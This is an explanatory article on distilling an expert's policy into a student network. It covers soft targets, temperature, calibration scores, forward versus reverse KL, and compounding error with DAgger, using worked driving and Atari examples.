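# Distilling an expert's policy into a student network, and what the student's confidence reveals

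## What does it mean to distil an expert's policy into a student?

Distillation is a machine learning method for training a new neural network, the student, to imitate an expert that already does some task well. The expert, which many papers call the "teacher", may be a larger network, a chess engine that searches through future moves, an agent that learned by trial and error, or a person. Engineers record what the expert does in many situations and train the student to do the same.

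When the task consists of choosing actions, the student copies a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) sets up the problem this way, so an answer of five hundred tokens counts as five hundred decisions in a row.

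### One decision, three actions

Suppose an automated car comes up behind a slow lorry and can follow it, overtake it or brake. The expert is a network that computes a score for each action: 2, 1 and 0. These are not yet probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write as

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

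where $z_i$ is the score of action $i$, $q_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. The last column below shows what a student might produce after training, close to the expert but not identical.

| Action | Expert's score | Expert's probability (soft target) | Expert's choice (hard target) | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Overtake | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.28 |
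| Brake | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.11 |

A soft target is the expert's whole probability distribution over actions, and a hard target is only the action it chose. The hard target here leaves out that overtaking was a reasonable second choice. Hinton and his co-authors give an example from image classification, in which a good classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot. The ratios between these small probabilities contain much of what the classifier has learned about how things resemble each other.

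Converting scores to probabilities still loses some information, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Ba and Caruana point out in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that scores of 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as scores of −10, 0 and 10, although the network that produced them treated the two cases very differently.

The probabilities also depend on the temperature. At $T = 0.5$ the lorry scores give "follow" a probability of 0.87, and at $T = 2$ only 0.51. When the expert is a classifier, $T = 1$ is arguably the natural setting, because its own training used the scores that way. A game-playing agent may have no natural setting. The experts copied in *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) produced forecasts of future reward, which became probabilities only when the experimenters picked a temperature.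 A human expert usually supplies only the action taken, with no scores. So the expert's apparent doubt in the training data sometimes depends partly on the engineers' choices.

In the table, the student's confidence is 0.61, the probability it gives its chosen action. Language models can also state their confidence in words ("I am 80 per cent sure"), but that number may not match the probabilities the model assigns.

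### Why people distil

The oldest reason for distilling a model is to reduce the computation needed to run it. The 2015 thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* describes distillation as moving knowledge from a "cumbersome" model into a "convenient" one. In a speech recognition experiment by Hinton's group, averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks raised the share of short audio frames classified correctly from 58.9% to 61.1%. Running ten networks for every user takes much more computation than running one, but a single network of the ordinary size reached 60.8% when trained on the averaged outputs.

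Distillation can also merge several experts into one. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to turn one language model into separate specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then trained a single student on all of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the starting model solved 35.8%, the specialist 51.2% and the merged student 50.4%. Averaged over the three fields, the student closed about 94% of the gap between the starting model and the specialists. It beat the mathematics specialist on one year's competition problems but fell 3.3 points short on another's. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of merger with twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each. They did not all fit on the processors at once, so the engineers loaded them one at a time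 as needed. Their combined size also suggests why serving all twelve to the public would be impractical.

A third use replaces slow search with a quick judgement. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate the legal moves in positions from ten million human games, at 50 milliseconds a move. That made 15.3 billion evaluations, or roughly 8,864 days of computing on one machine. They trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the engine's estimated chance of winning after each move. The network then played the move with the highest prediction, without searching through future positions. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but that rating overstates its strength. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish at the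 setting that produced the training data was rated 2713, so the student failed to capture a good deal of what the search did.

The last motive comes from robotics, where the student may have to work with poorer sensors than the expert. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), the expert driver received an overhead map of the simulated road, and the student learned to predict the expert's path from a camera image alone. The gap is wider in *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026). Its expert learned in a simulation with access to quantities that no wearable device measures, while its student computes the torque for the wearer's hip from the last 0.95 seconds of a single gyroscope signal. In the one trial the paper plots, the student's torque followed the expert's closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match).

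Hidden information, which the papers call "privileged information", is information the expert could observe and the student cannot. It limits how closely the student can copy the expert, however much the student trains. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), if the expert relies on a fact that the student cannot infer from its own observations so far, exact imitation may be impossible, and the student has to either learn a response that still works without that fact or get better sensors.

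### From model compression to policy distillation

Bucilă and colleagues published the idea in 2006, before it was called distillation, under the name model compression. As Ba and Caruana describe it, they ran unlabelled data through a large ensemble of models and trained a small network on the ensemble's scores instead of on true labels. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

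In 2014, Ba and Caruana trained a network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units to recognise speech sounds. Trained on the original labels, it got 23.1% of the sounds wrong. A network of about the same size that was trained to copy an ensemble of nine deeper networks got 21.6% wrong, compared with 18.5% for the ensemble. A single-layer network of that size could evidently represent the better solution, but training on the labels had failed to find it. Ba and Caruana also note that a student that copied its expert perfectly would make exactly the same mistakes.

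Hinton and his co-authors introduced the term "distillation" in 2015, along with the idea of raising the temperature so that small probabilities in the soft targets count for more. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still got most of the 3s in the test right, and after they corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the expert's soft targets for images of other digits.

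Later that year, Rusu and colleagues extended the method to neural-network agents that played Atari games, and called it policy distillation. Other researchers had already used imitation learning, in which a student copies an expert's actions, to train Atari players on the choices of a slow tree search, but Rusu's group added the soft targets.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of one half can mean very different things. Suppose you have a fair coin and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with no evidence about which. Before the first toss, the sensible probability of heads is one half for both. After you see one toss of each, the probability of heads on the next toss is either 1 or 0 for the trick coin, but it is still one half for the fair coin and will stay there however many times you toss it.

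The fair coin's uncertainty is randomness, which more data would not remove. (The technical word is aleatoric.) The joke coin's is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and a single observation removes all of it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard way to separate the two:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

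Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, $y$ is the outcome, $x$ is the situation, and $\theta$ stands for the possible states of the world, or possible networks, that fit the evidence so far. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the randomness that would remain even if we knew $\theta$, and the last term, the mutual information, measures how much the predictions differ across the possible values of $\theta$. Both coins start with a total of one bit, which divides into 1 + 0 for the fair coin and 0 + 1 for the joke coin.

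Separating ignorance from randomness requires comparing several possibilities, and a trained network is only one. Its output is a single distribution, which gives the total uncertainty but not the split. Lin and colleagues note that if a single language model is treated as the whole range of possibilities, the ignorance term is zero by construction, and uncertainty due to ignorance is counted as randomness. The distinction matters in practice because an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for looking something up or handing the decision to someone else.

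### How to score a confidence figure

We can check a confidence figure against events, whatever the figure means. Confidence is calibrated for a given event if the event's frequency matches the confidence, so that the event happens in 80% of all decisions with confidence 0.8. With $c$ for the confidence and $Y = 1$ when the event happens, the condition is $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every value $p$ that the confidence takes.

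For example, two students could make the same hundred decisions but differ in their confidence, meaning the probability they assign to each action being correct. Student A has confidence 0.9 in fifty of the decisions, of which 40 are correct, and 0.6 in the other fifty, of which 30 are correct. Student B has confidence 0.7 in all hundred.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.70 | 0.70 |
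| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Ranking (AUROC) | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and share correct across bins of decisions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its size. Student A's confidence is off by 0.1 on half its decisions and exact on the rest, so its error is 0.05. Here, that is also its overconfidence gap, the mean confidence minus the share correct. Student B has an error of zero, but it gives no help to anyone who wants to know which of its decisions to check.

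The Brier score reflects some of this. It is the average of $(c - Y)^2$ over all decisions, so confident errors raise it sharply, and it falls when a student separates easy cases from hard ones. Student A's miscalibration adds 0.005 to its score and the separation subtracts 0.010, so it does slightly better than Student B.

Ranking depends only on the order of the confidence values, and it is good when correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Student B gives every answer the same confidence, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A student can rank well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if its confidence rises only from 0.95 to 0.99 as its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

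The calibration error also has a weakness. Lin and colleagues point out that it depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and that a different choice can change which method ranks first.

### Four questions behind one number

All these scores require someone to name the event first. For a student that copies an expert, there are at least four things a reader might take a confidence of 0.97 to be about:

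1. Would the expert do this?
2. Is it the right thing to do?
3. Does the student know this kind of case, in the sense that its training covered it well enough?
4. Did the expert know this kind of case?

A student can be right about what the expert would do even when the expert is wrong about what to do. Suppose an expert driver learned in a simulator where every object on the road was solid, so it brakes hard for plastic bags. The student has copied hundreds of these stops and gives "brake" a probability of 0.97 when a bag blows across a motorway. The expert would brake, but braking is wrong with a lorry close behind. The student saw plenty of bags in training, but the expert never learned that they aren't solid. This is a blind spot, a kind of situation in which the expert is systematically wrong and gives no sign of it. The reverse happens at a foggy roundabout that the expert handles easily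 but that came up only twice in the student's training data, because there the student lacks knowledge that the expert has.

Each question also needs its own evidence. Observing the expert in the same situation shows whether it would brake. Whether braking is right depends on what happens on the road, regardless of what the expert does. To assess the student's knowledge, one can check how much of its training resembled the case, or train several students separately and see whether they disagree. Finding out whether the expert knew what it was doing requires testing the expert itself, not just the student, on cases with known answers.

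## How is the student trained to match the expert's choices?

Engineers record the expert's outputs in many situations, then adjust the student's parameters in small steps so that its outputs in those situations come closer to the expert's. A formula called the loss measures the remaining mismatch. Engineers can choose from several losses, and the choice affects both how well the student performs and how confident it becomes.

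### Recording the expert and fitting the student

Later work on distilling game-playing agents followed the method of Rusu and colleagues. Their experts were deep Q-networks (DQNs), one for each Atari game. A DQN takes in the last few screens and computes an action value for every possible move. The action value is a forecast of the total future reward if the agent makes that move and then plays as well as it can, with distant rewards counting for less. The agent makes the move with the highest value.

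When an expert had finished learning, the researchers froze its parameters and let it play. Many Atari games run the same way every time, so they varied the recordings by starting each game with up to 30 idle moves and replacing 5% of the expert's moves with random ones. They stored the screens and the expert's action values in a buffer that held ten hours of play, or 540,000 decisions. After each new hour of play, the student made 10,000 small updates on random batches from the buffer. It learned from a total of 500 hours of play, less than half of what the expert had needed, and never received any reward.

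All the recorded situations came from the expert's play. Once the student plays on its own, it will eventually reach situations the expert never did, so many later methods train on the student's play instead.

### Three losses

Suppose the expert's values for three actions are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50. Rusu and colleagues compared three ways of training a student on such values. In the formulas, $\mathbf{q}^E(s)$ and $\mathbf{q}^S(s)$ are the outputs of the expert and the student in situation $s$, $\pi_S(a \mid s)$ is the probability the student gives action $a$ after a softmax at temperature 1, and $a^*$ is the expert's highest-valued action.

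$$L_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_s \log \pi_S(a^* \mid s)$$

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_s \lVert \mathbf{q}^E(s) - \mathbf{q}^S(s) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_s \sum_a p_\tau(a \mid s) \log \frac{p_\tau(a \mid s)}{\pi_S(a \mid s)}, \qquad p_\tau = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{q}^E / \tau)$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses a hard target, which puts all the probability on the expert's best action (1, 0, 0 in the example). The NLL falls as the student gives that action more probability, and it uses no other information from the expert.

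Mean squared error (MSE) loss trains the student to match all three of the expert's action values, which preserves the fact that the expert expects a reward of about 1. The student therefore also outputs action values, which have to be converted to get probabilities.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Because the target comes from a softmax, it keeps the differences between action values but drops their overall level. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much those differences affect the target. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (2023) says that a temperature above 1 makes minimizing KL more like matching the expert's scores, while one below 1 makes it more like matching the expert's choices.

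Rusu and colleagues compared the losses on four games by training students with the same architecture as the expert. They started the test games from positions that professional human players had reached, so a student could not score well by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

| Game | Expert | Student, squared error | Student, log-likelihood | Student, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 102.9 | 235.9 | 287.8 |
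| Freeway | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 26.7 |
| Pong | 16.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Q*bert | 4589.8 | 5607.3 | 6773.5 | 7112.8 |

The student trained with KL did best in every game, and the one trained with squared error did worst. The differences in Freeway and Pong are small, and most of the evidence against squared error comes from Breakout, where the squared-error student scored only a third of what its expert did. In Q*bert, even the squared-error student beat its expert.

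The student failed in Breakout even though training reduced the squared error. Rusu and colleagues explain that the best action often wins by a very small margin, and squared error gives small margins little weight. An agent that makes fifteen decisions a second can usually move a moment later and lose almost nothing, so its action values lie close together. In the example, a student that outputs 0.98, 1.00 and 0.50 has a squared error of only 0.0008 but picks the wrong action. A student that outputs 1.10, 1.08 and 0.60 picks the right one, though its error is 0.03, nearly forty times as large. Picking the wrong action once loses only 0.02 in value if the agent plays well afterwards, but a student that repeats the mistake many times a second could lose much more.

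Log-likelihood has the opposite weakness. When two actions are nearly tied, small errors left over from the expert's training may decide which one ranks higher, and the student then learns that action as if it were the only correct answer. With KL at a temperature of 0.01, values of 1.000 and 0.999 become probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, so the actions remain nearly tied. Values of 1.00 and 0.98 become 0.88 and 0.12, a large enough difference for the student to learn.

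### Smaller students and a student of ten games

After choosing KL, Rusu and colleagues shrank the student. The expert had 1.69 million parameters. Students with 25%, 7% and 4% as many parameters averaged 108%, 102% and 84% of the expert's score over ten games. These averages are geometric means, which suit games with very different scoring. All three students did slightly better than the expert in Freeway, but they reached only 79%, 49% and 21% of its score in Space Invaders. A student with a good average can therefore still have lost most of the expert's skill in a particular game.

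The researchers also trained one student on all ten experts. It had four times as many parameters as a single expert and a separate output layer for each game. On average it reached 89.3% of its experts' scores, ranging from 32% in Space Invaders to 155% in Seaquest. On a set of three games, a single network trained by reward on all three at once reached 83.5% of the single-game experts' scores, while students of about the same size reached 105.1% with log-likelihood and 116.9% with KL. On ten games, preliminary attempts at joint training by reward failed to beat chance in most of them. The researchers suspected that the games' policies interfered with each other and that their different reward scales made action values hard to learn together. A distilled student learns action probabilities instead, which are on the same scale in every game.

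In the last experiment, the student copied a DQN expert that was still learning. Whenever the DQN reached a new best score, the student began to imitate that version of it. The student's scores were much steadier than the DQN's, which swung widely during training.

### How the temperature changes the student's confidence

The three action values from the example give very different targets at different temperatures.

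| Action value | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The expert has the same forecasts and would choose the same action in all three columns, but a student that learned its target perfectly would be 39%, 55% or 88% confident in that action, depending on the temperature the engineers picked. The scale of the rewards also affects the student's confidence. If the game awarded ten times as many points for everything, and the expert's values grew to match, a student trained at a temperature of 0.1 would be 88% confident instead of 55%.

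Rusu and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01 because it worked best, not to give the student a particular confidence, such as the 88% in the example. Green, Vineyard and Koç (2019), in *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization*, explain why such a low temperature helps. At a temperature of 1, the target may be almost uniform, so a small error in the student's output can make the wrong action the most probable. Sharpening the target leaves more room for error. Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, used a temperature of 0.1 to turn DQNs into controllers with two to six if-then rules. In the example, that change alone would lower the student's confidence from 88% to 55%.

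The KL loss above divides only the expert's values by $\tau$, not the student's scores. To match a target of 0.88 and 0.12, the student therefore has to produce scores that are a hundred times as far apart as the expert's, such as 100, 98 and 50. It keeps those scores after training, so its confidence stays at 0.88. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) also applies the temperature only to the expert, when training agents that manage mobile phone networks.

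Hinton and colleagues divided both networks' scores by the same temperature during training, then set the student's temperature back to 1. A student that matches the expert perfectly this way learns scores of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50, possibly all shifted by the same constant, so its final confidence is 0.39 whatever the training temperature.

Real students don't match perfectly, and then a shared temperature determines which errors get corrected. Let $z_i$ be the student's score for option $i$ and $v_i$ the expert's, with $q_i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probabilities and $N$ the number of options. Hinton and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is

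$$\frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i) \approx \frac{1}{N T^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

The approximation replaces $e^{x}$ with $1 + x$, which is accurate when $T$ is large compared with the scores, and it assumes that each network's scores average zero. The right-hand side is the slope of a squared error on the scores, so matching scores by squared error is the high-temperature limit of distillation. At lower temperatures, the loss puts little weight on matching the expert's scores for options it rates far below average. That can help a small student, which lacks the capacity to match those scores as well. On handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each layer did about equally well at every temperature above 8, but a student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

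For language models, the best temperature seems to be 1. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 with students of four sizes, and 1 gave the best predictions of real text at every size. They reason that most sentences can continue in many valid ways, so the student needs to learn the expert's original probabilities, which any other temperature distorts.

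Image classification experiments give more direct evidence that temperature affects calibration. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that adjusting an overconfident expert's temperature to improve its calibration also made the student more accurate and better calibrated. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which trained a small network on blended pairs of images, choosing the temperature meant trading accuracy against calibration, so the most accurate setting may not give the most trustworthy confidence.

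### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence gives a different result if the expert and the student trade places. With $p$ for the expert's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, the two versions are

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

Forward KL averages over the expert's choices and becomes large when the expert often takes an action to which the student assigns low probability. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices and becomes large when the student often takes an action that the expert would almost never take. Rusu and colleagues used forward KL.

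Imagine a van that has broken down in the middle lane of a motorway. The expert passes it on the left or the right equally often and almost never drives straight on. Its distribution has two peaks. Now suppose the student is so limited that its probabilities can have only one peak, so it can't make both sides likely and the middle unlikely. The table shows the best such student under each version of KL, with entropy and divergence in bits. (Swapping left and right would give equally good students.)

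| | Left | Straight on | Right | Entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 1.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Best student under forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 1.74 |
| Best student under reverse KL | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.88 |

The forward-KL student covers both of the expert's options, but in doing so assigns a probability of 0.25 to hitting the van. The reverse-KL student mostly avoids the van by committing to one side. It is 92% confident in passing on the left, although the expert had no preference for the left.

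Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that the extra spread under forward KL follows an exact rule. For a student with a softmax output whose training has settled,

$$\text{student's entropy} = \text{expert's entropy} + \text{remaining forward KL}$$

on average over the training situations. The student with the van obeys it, since 1.01 + 0.49 = 1.50. Under forward KL, then, a student that can't keep up with its expert becomes less certain than the expert on average, not more. But part of its doubt comes from its own limitations and says nothing about what the expert knew.

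Reverse KL has no such rule, though it usually makes the student more certain than the expert. In a simplified model, Zucchet and Linderman found that this effect reverses when the student has far too many situations to learn or the expert spreads its probability very widely. They saw no reversal on average in real language models. They trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using each of three experts. With every expert, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the text came from the expert or the student.

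If the student can match the expert, both versions lead to the same result, and they produce nearly the same updates once the student is close. The choice between them matters when the student starts far from the expert's policy or, as often happens with a much smaller student, can't match it.

Many methods for language models use reverse KL, which they can estimate from one token at a time. The student picks a token, and its reward is the logarithm of the expert's probability for that token minus the logarithm of its own. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested this on an artificial expert with 80 options, five of them more likely than the rest, and a student restricted to ten options at a time. The student's top choice changed about 7 times during training when the expert's distribution was sharp and about 84 times when it was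 flat. In the flat case, the student's final top choice could depend largely on when training stops.

The same researchers compared a real expert and student on competition mathematics. The expert was noticeably uncertain (entropy of at least 1) at 18.5% of tokens, and the student at only 6.8%. Two separate questions are whether a different loss can preserve the expert's spread and whether that spread reflects ignorance.

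Some losses push confidence up even further. Reverse KL has two parts:

$$\text{reverse KL} = -\sum_a q(a) \log p(a) - H(q)$$

The first part is smallest when the student puts all its probability on the expert's favourite action. The second part, the student's entropy $H(q)$, rewards it for keeping some probability on other actions. Two of the methods compared in *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) minimise only the first part, averaged over the student's own play. For a single decision, the ideal student under such a loss is 100% confident, even if the expert favoured the action by only 51% to 49%.

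A paper that reports "KL divergence" may mean forward or reverse KL. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, presents the loss as the usual choice for stochastic policies and writes it with the student first, which makes it reverse KL. The choice of loss can substantially affect the student's confidence. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) compared six ways of training students based on GPT-2, a small language model. Their average confidence ranged from 0.67 with forward KL to 0.79 with a method the paper proposes.

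Researchers disagree about which version is better. Busbridge and colleagues found that forward KL consistently produced better students when they distilled general language models from scratch. *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) reports no consensus on which is preferable for language models in general. The choice may depend on the purpose, because a student can ignore half of the expert's options if it only has to produce one good answer, but not if it has to show where the expert was undecided.

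### What different experts provide

Not every expert provides action values, as a DQN does. With other kinds of output, the student's probabilities have a different meaning.

Some experts are stochastic policies, which compute a probability for each action and then sample an action from those probabilities. Green and colleagues recorded the probabilities of such experts in ten Atari games and trained students on them with forward KL. They did not sharpen the targets, because the expert already acts according to these probabilities, so no conversion temperature affects the students' confidence. Students with 25% and 6% of the expert's parameters reached 94% and 85% of its score, and further training by reward raised these figures to 100% and 89%. A target probability of 0.5 means that the expert takes the action half the time, not that it doubts whether the action is good. For example, the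 expert that passes the van on either side may be quite sure that both sides are safe.

If engineers record only one action per situation, how they pick it affects the student's confidence. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the engineers sample from those probabilities each time, the first action makes up 60% of the examples and the student learns a probability of 0.6. If they always record the more likely action, the student learns a probability close to 1. Busbridge and colleagues found the same effect in language models. Students trained only on the expert's top token were overconfident about real text, while students trained on the full distribution were well calibrated.

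A tree search explores possible continuations of a game and returns more often to moves that look promising. Its visit counts can serve as a soft target. If a search makes 800 visits and divides them 480, 240 and 80 among three moves, the target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Temperature is usually applied by raising each count to the power $1/\tau$ before dividing by the total. At $\tau = 0.5$, the same search gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A longer search will usually concentrate its visits on one move, so a student that copies it will be more confident because the search used more computation. A tree search also needs a model of the game to try moves in. Rusu and colleagues point out that the search earlier researchers had used to train superhuman Atari players had access to the game's true state, which the student did not see.

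In robotics the expert often outputs a steering angle or a set of joint torques instead of choosing from a list. If it always gives the same output in the same situation, *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* gives squared error as the general loss. A student trained this way outputs a single value, with no probability to serve as its confidence. Squared error is also risky when the recordings contain two good answers for situations the student can't distinguish, because the prediction that minimises the error is their average. If the expert steered left around a van in one recording and right in another, the average could steer the student into the van.

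When the expert is a person, engineers usually have only the person's actions. They can't compute reverse KL from these, because it requires the person's probability for whatever the student does. They can still minimise forward KL, which equals the average of $-\log q(a)$ over the expert's actions minus the expert's entropy. The student can't change the expert's entropy, so minimising the first term is enough. That term is the log-likelihood loss applied to the actions people took. As Zucchet and Linderman note, ordinary language-model training is distillation of this kind, with the writers of the training text as the expert. By their rule, a fully trained model's average entropy should equal its loss on the training data, and they found close agreement in the OLMo 2 family of language models.

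The student can learn how often people act in a certain way, but not why. If 700 of 1,000 recorded drivers pull out at a certain kind of junction and 300 wait, the best prediction is a 0.7 probability of pulling out. The student's confidence is 0.7 whether every driver pulls out seven times in ten, 70% of drivers always pull out and the others never do, or they all respond to something the recording doesn't show, such as a wave from another driver.

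## On whose situations is the student trained, and why does it matter?

In behaviour cloning, the student learns only from recordings of the expert's own runs. When the student then acts alone, a mistake can take it into a situation the expert never encountered. The recordings contain nothing about such situations, so the student's next choice is more likely to be wrong too, a problem known as compounding error.

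*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a student that learned to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get free when right up against one. The student often ended up in that position and stayed there. More recordings of the planner didn't help, because they only contained more well-timed jumps.

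### A 1% error over 100 steps

Suppose a student chooses wrongly in 1% of the situations from the expert's runs, and it has to make 100 decisions in a row. The chance that it makes no mistakes is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. In the other 63% of runs, the damage depends on what happens after the first mistake.

| What happens after a mistake | Expected wrong decisions in 100 |
|---|---|
| The student is back on the expert's path at the next step | 1 |
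| The student stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| The student never gets back | 37 |

The middle row describes a student that has to write two symbols in alternation, and does so by writing the opposite of its last symbol. After one slip, every symbol is in the wrong place until it slips again. Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in an example of this kind, with $T$ for the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ for the error rate:

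$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

In the last row, the student is wrong at step $t$ if it has made a mistake at any point up to then, which has probability $1 - 0.99^t$. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an expected 37 wrong steps.

If a student never recovers from its first mistake, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples its expected number of wrong decisions. With an error rate of 0.01% per step, such a student makes about 0.5 wrong decisions on average in 100 steps and about 2 in 200. The longer run has twice as many chances for a first mistake, and on average twice as many steps remain after it.

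The classical bound has the same shape. If every step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the extra cost could be as high as 100, the maximum for any run, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound can't be improved in general, because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

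### Asking the expert about the student's situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert acts, and engineers train a first student on the recordings.
2. The student acts.
3. For each situation the student reached, the expert supplies the action it would have taken.
4. Engineers add these situations and actions to the data, then train a new student on everything collected so far.
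5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the student that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions during the early rounds. Otherwise a poor first student may fill the data with situations that a better student would never reach.

Once $\varepsilon$ measures errors in the student's own situations, a better bound applies:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

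Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound comes from starting with a run in which the expert makes every decision, then handing the decisions to the student one at a time, from first to last. Each handover changes the cost only if the student and the expert disagree at that step, which happens with average probability $\varepsilon$ and adds at most $u$. There are $T$ handovers, so together they add at most $uT\varepsilon$ to the expected cost. DAgger's guarantee has this form, plus a constant, if it runs for enough rounds.

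With a 1% error rate, 100 steps and $u = 3$, the extra cost is at most 3. But if a single wrong action can ruin the run, $u$ is close to 100 and the advantage disappears. The error rate may also be higher than in plain copying, because the student has to match the expert in a wider range of situations.

The gain from DAgger can be large. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a floating race track in a video game, with a human as the expert. When they used only the human's laps, the controller kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger and one new lap per round, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a handwriting task, where the student read a word letter by letter, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 85.5% of letters. The student's earlier decisions mattered less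 in that task because its guess at the previous letter was only a small part of its next input. So DAgger helps most when the student's actions strongly affect what it sees next.

The method needs an expert that can answer questions throughout training, which takes a lot of time when the expert is a person (some variants ask only when the student is in doubt). In *Data augmentation for efficient learning from parametric experts*, Galashov, Merel and Heess (2022) used an easier way to cover situations near the expert's path when the expert is a network. They added small random changes to the recorded situations and asked the expert what it would do in each altered one. On simulated bodies that had to run or insert a peg, this took far fewer expert runs than plain copying. Keeping the original action for the altered situation brought almost no benefit, because a body that leans a little further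 needs a different correction, and only the expert can supply it. But small random changes don't produce the situations a student reaches after a long drift from the expert's path.

### When plain copying is enough

The squared term was long a standard argument for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain copying can avoid it with the ordinary log-likelihood loss. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a run can earn, $n$ the number of recorded runs, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the student could represent. Suppose that one of these is the expert's own policy, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward the student loses compared with the expert is at most

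$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

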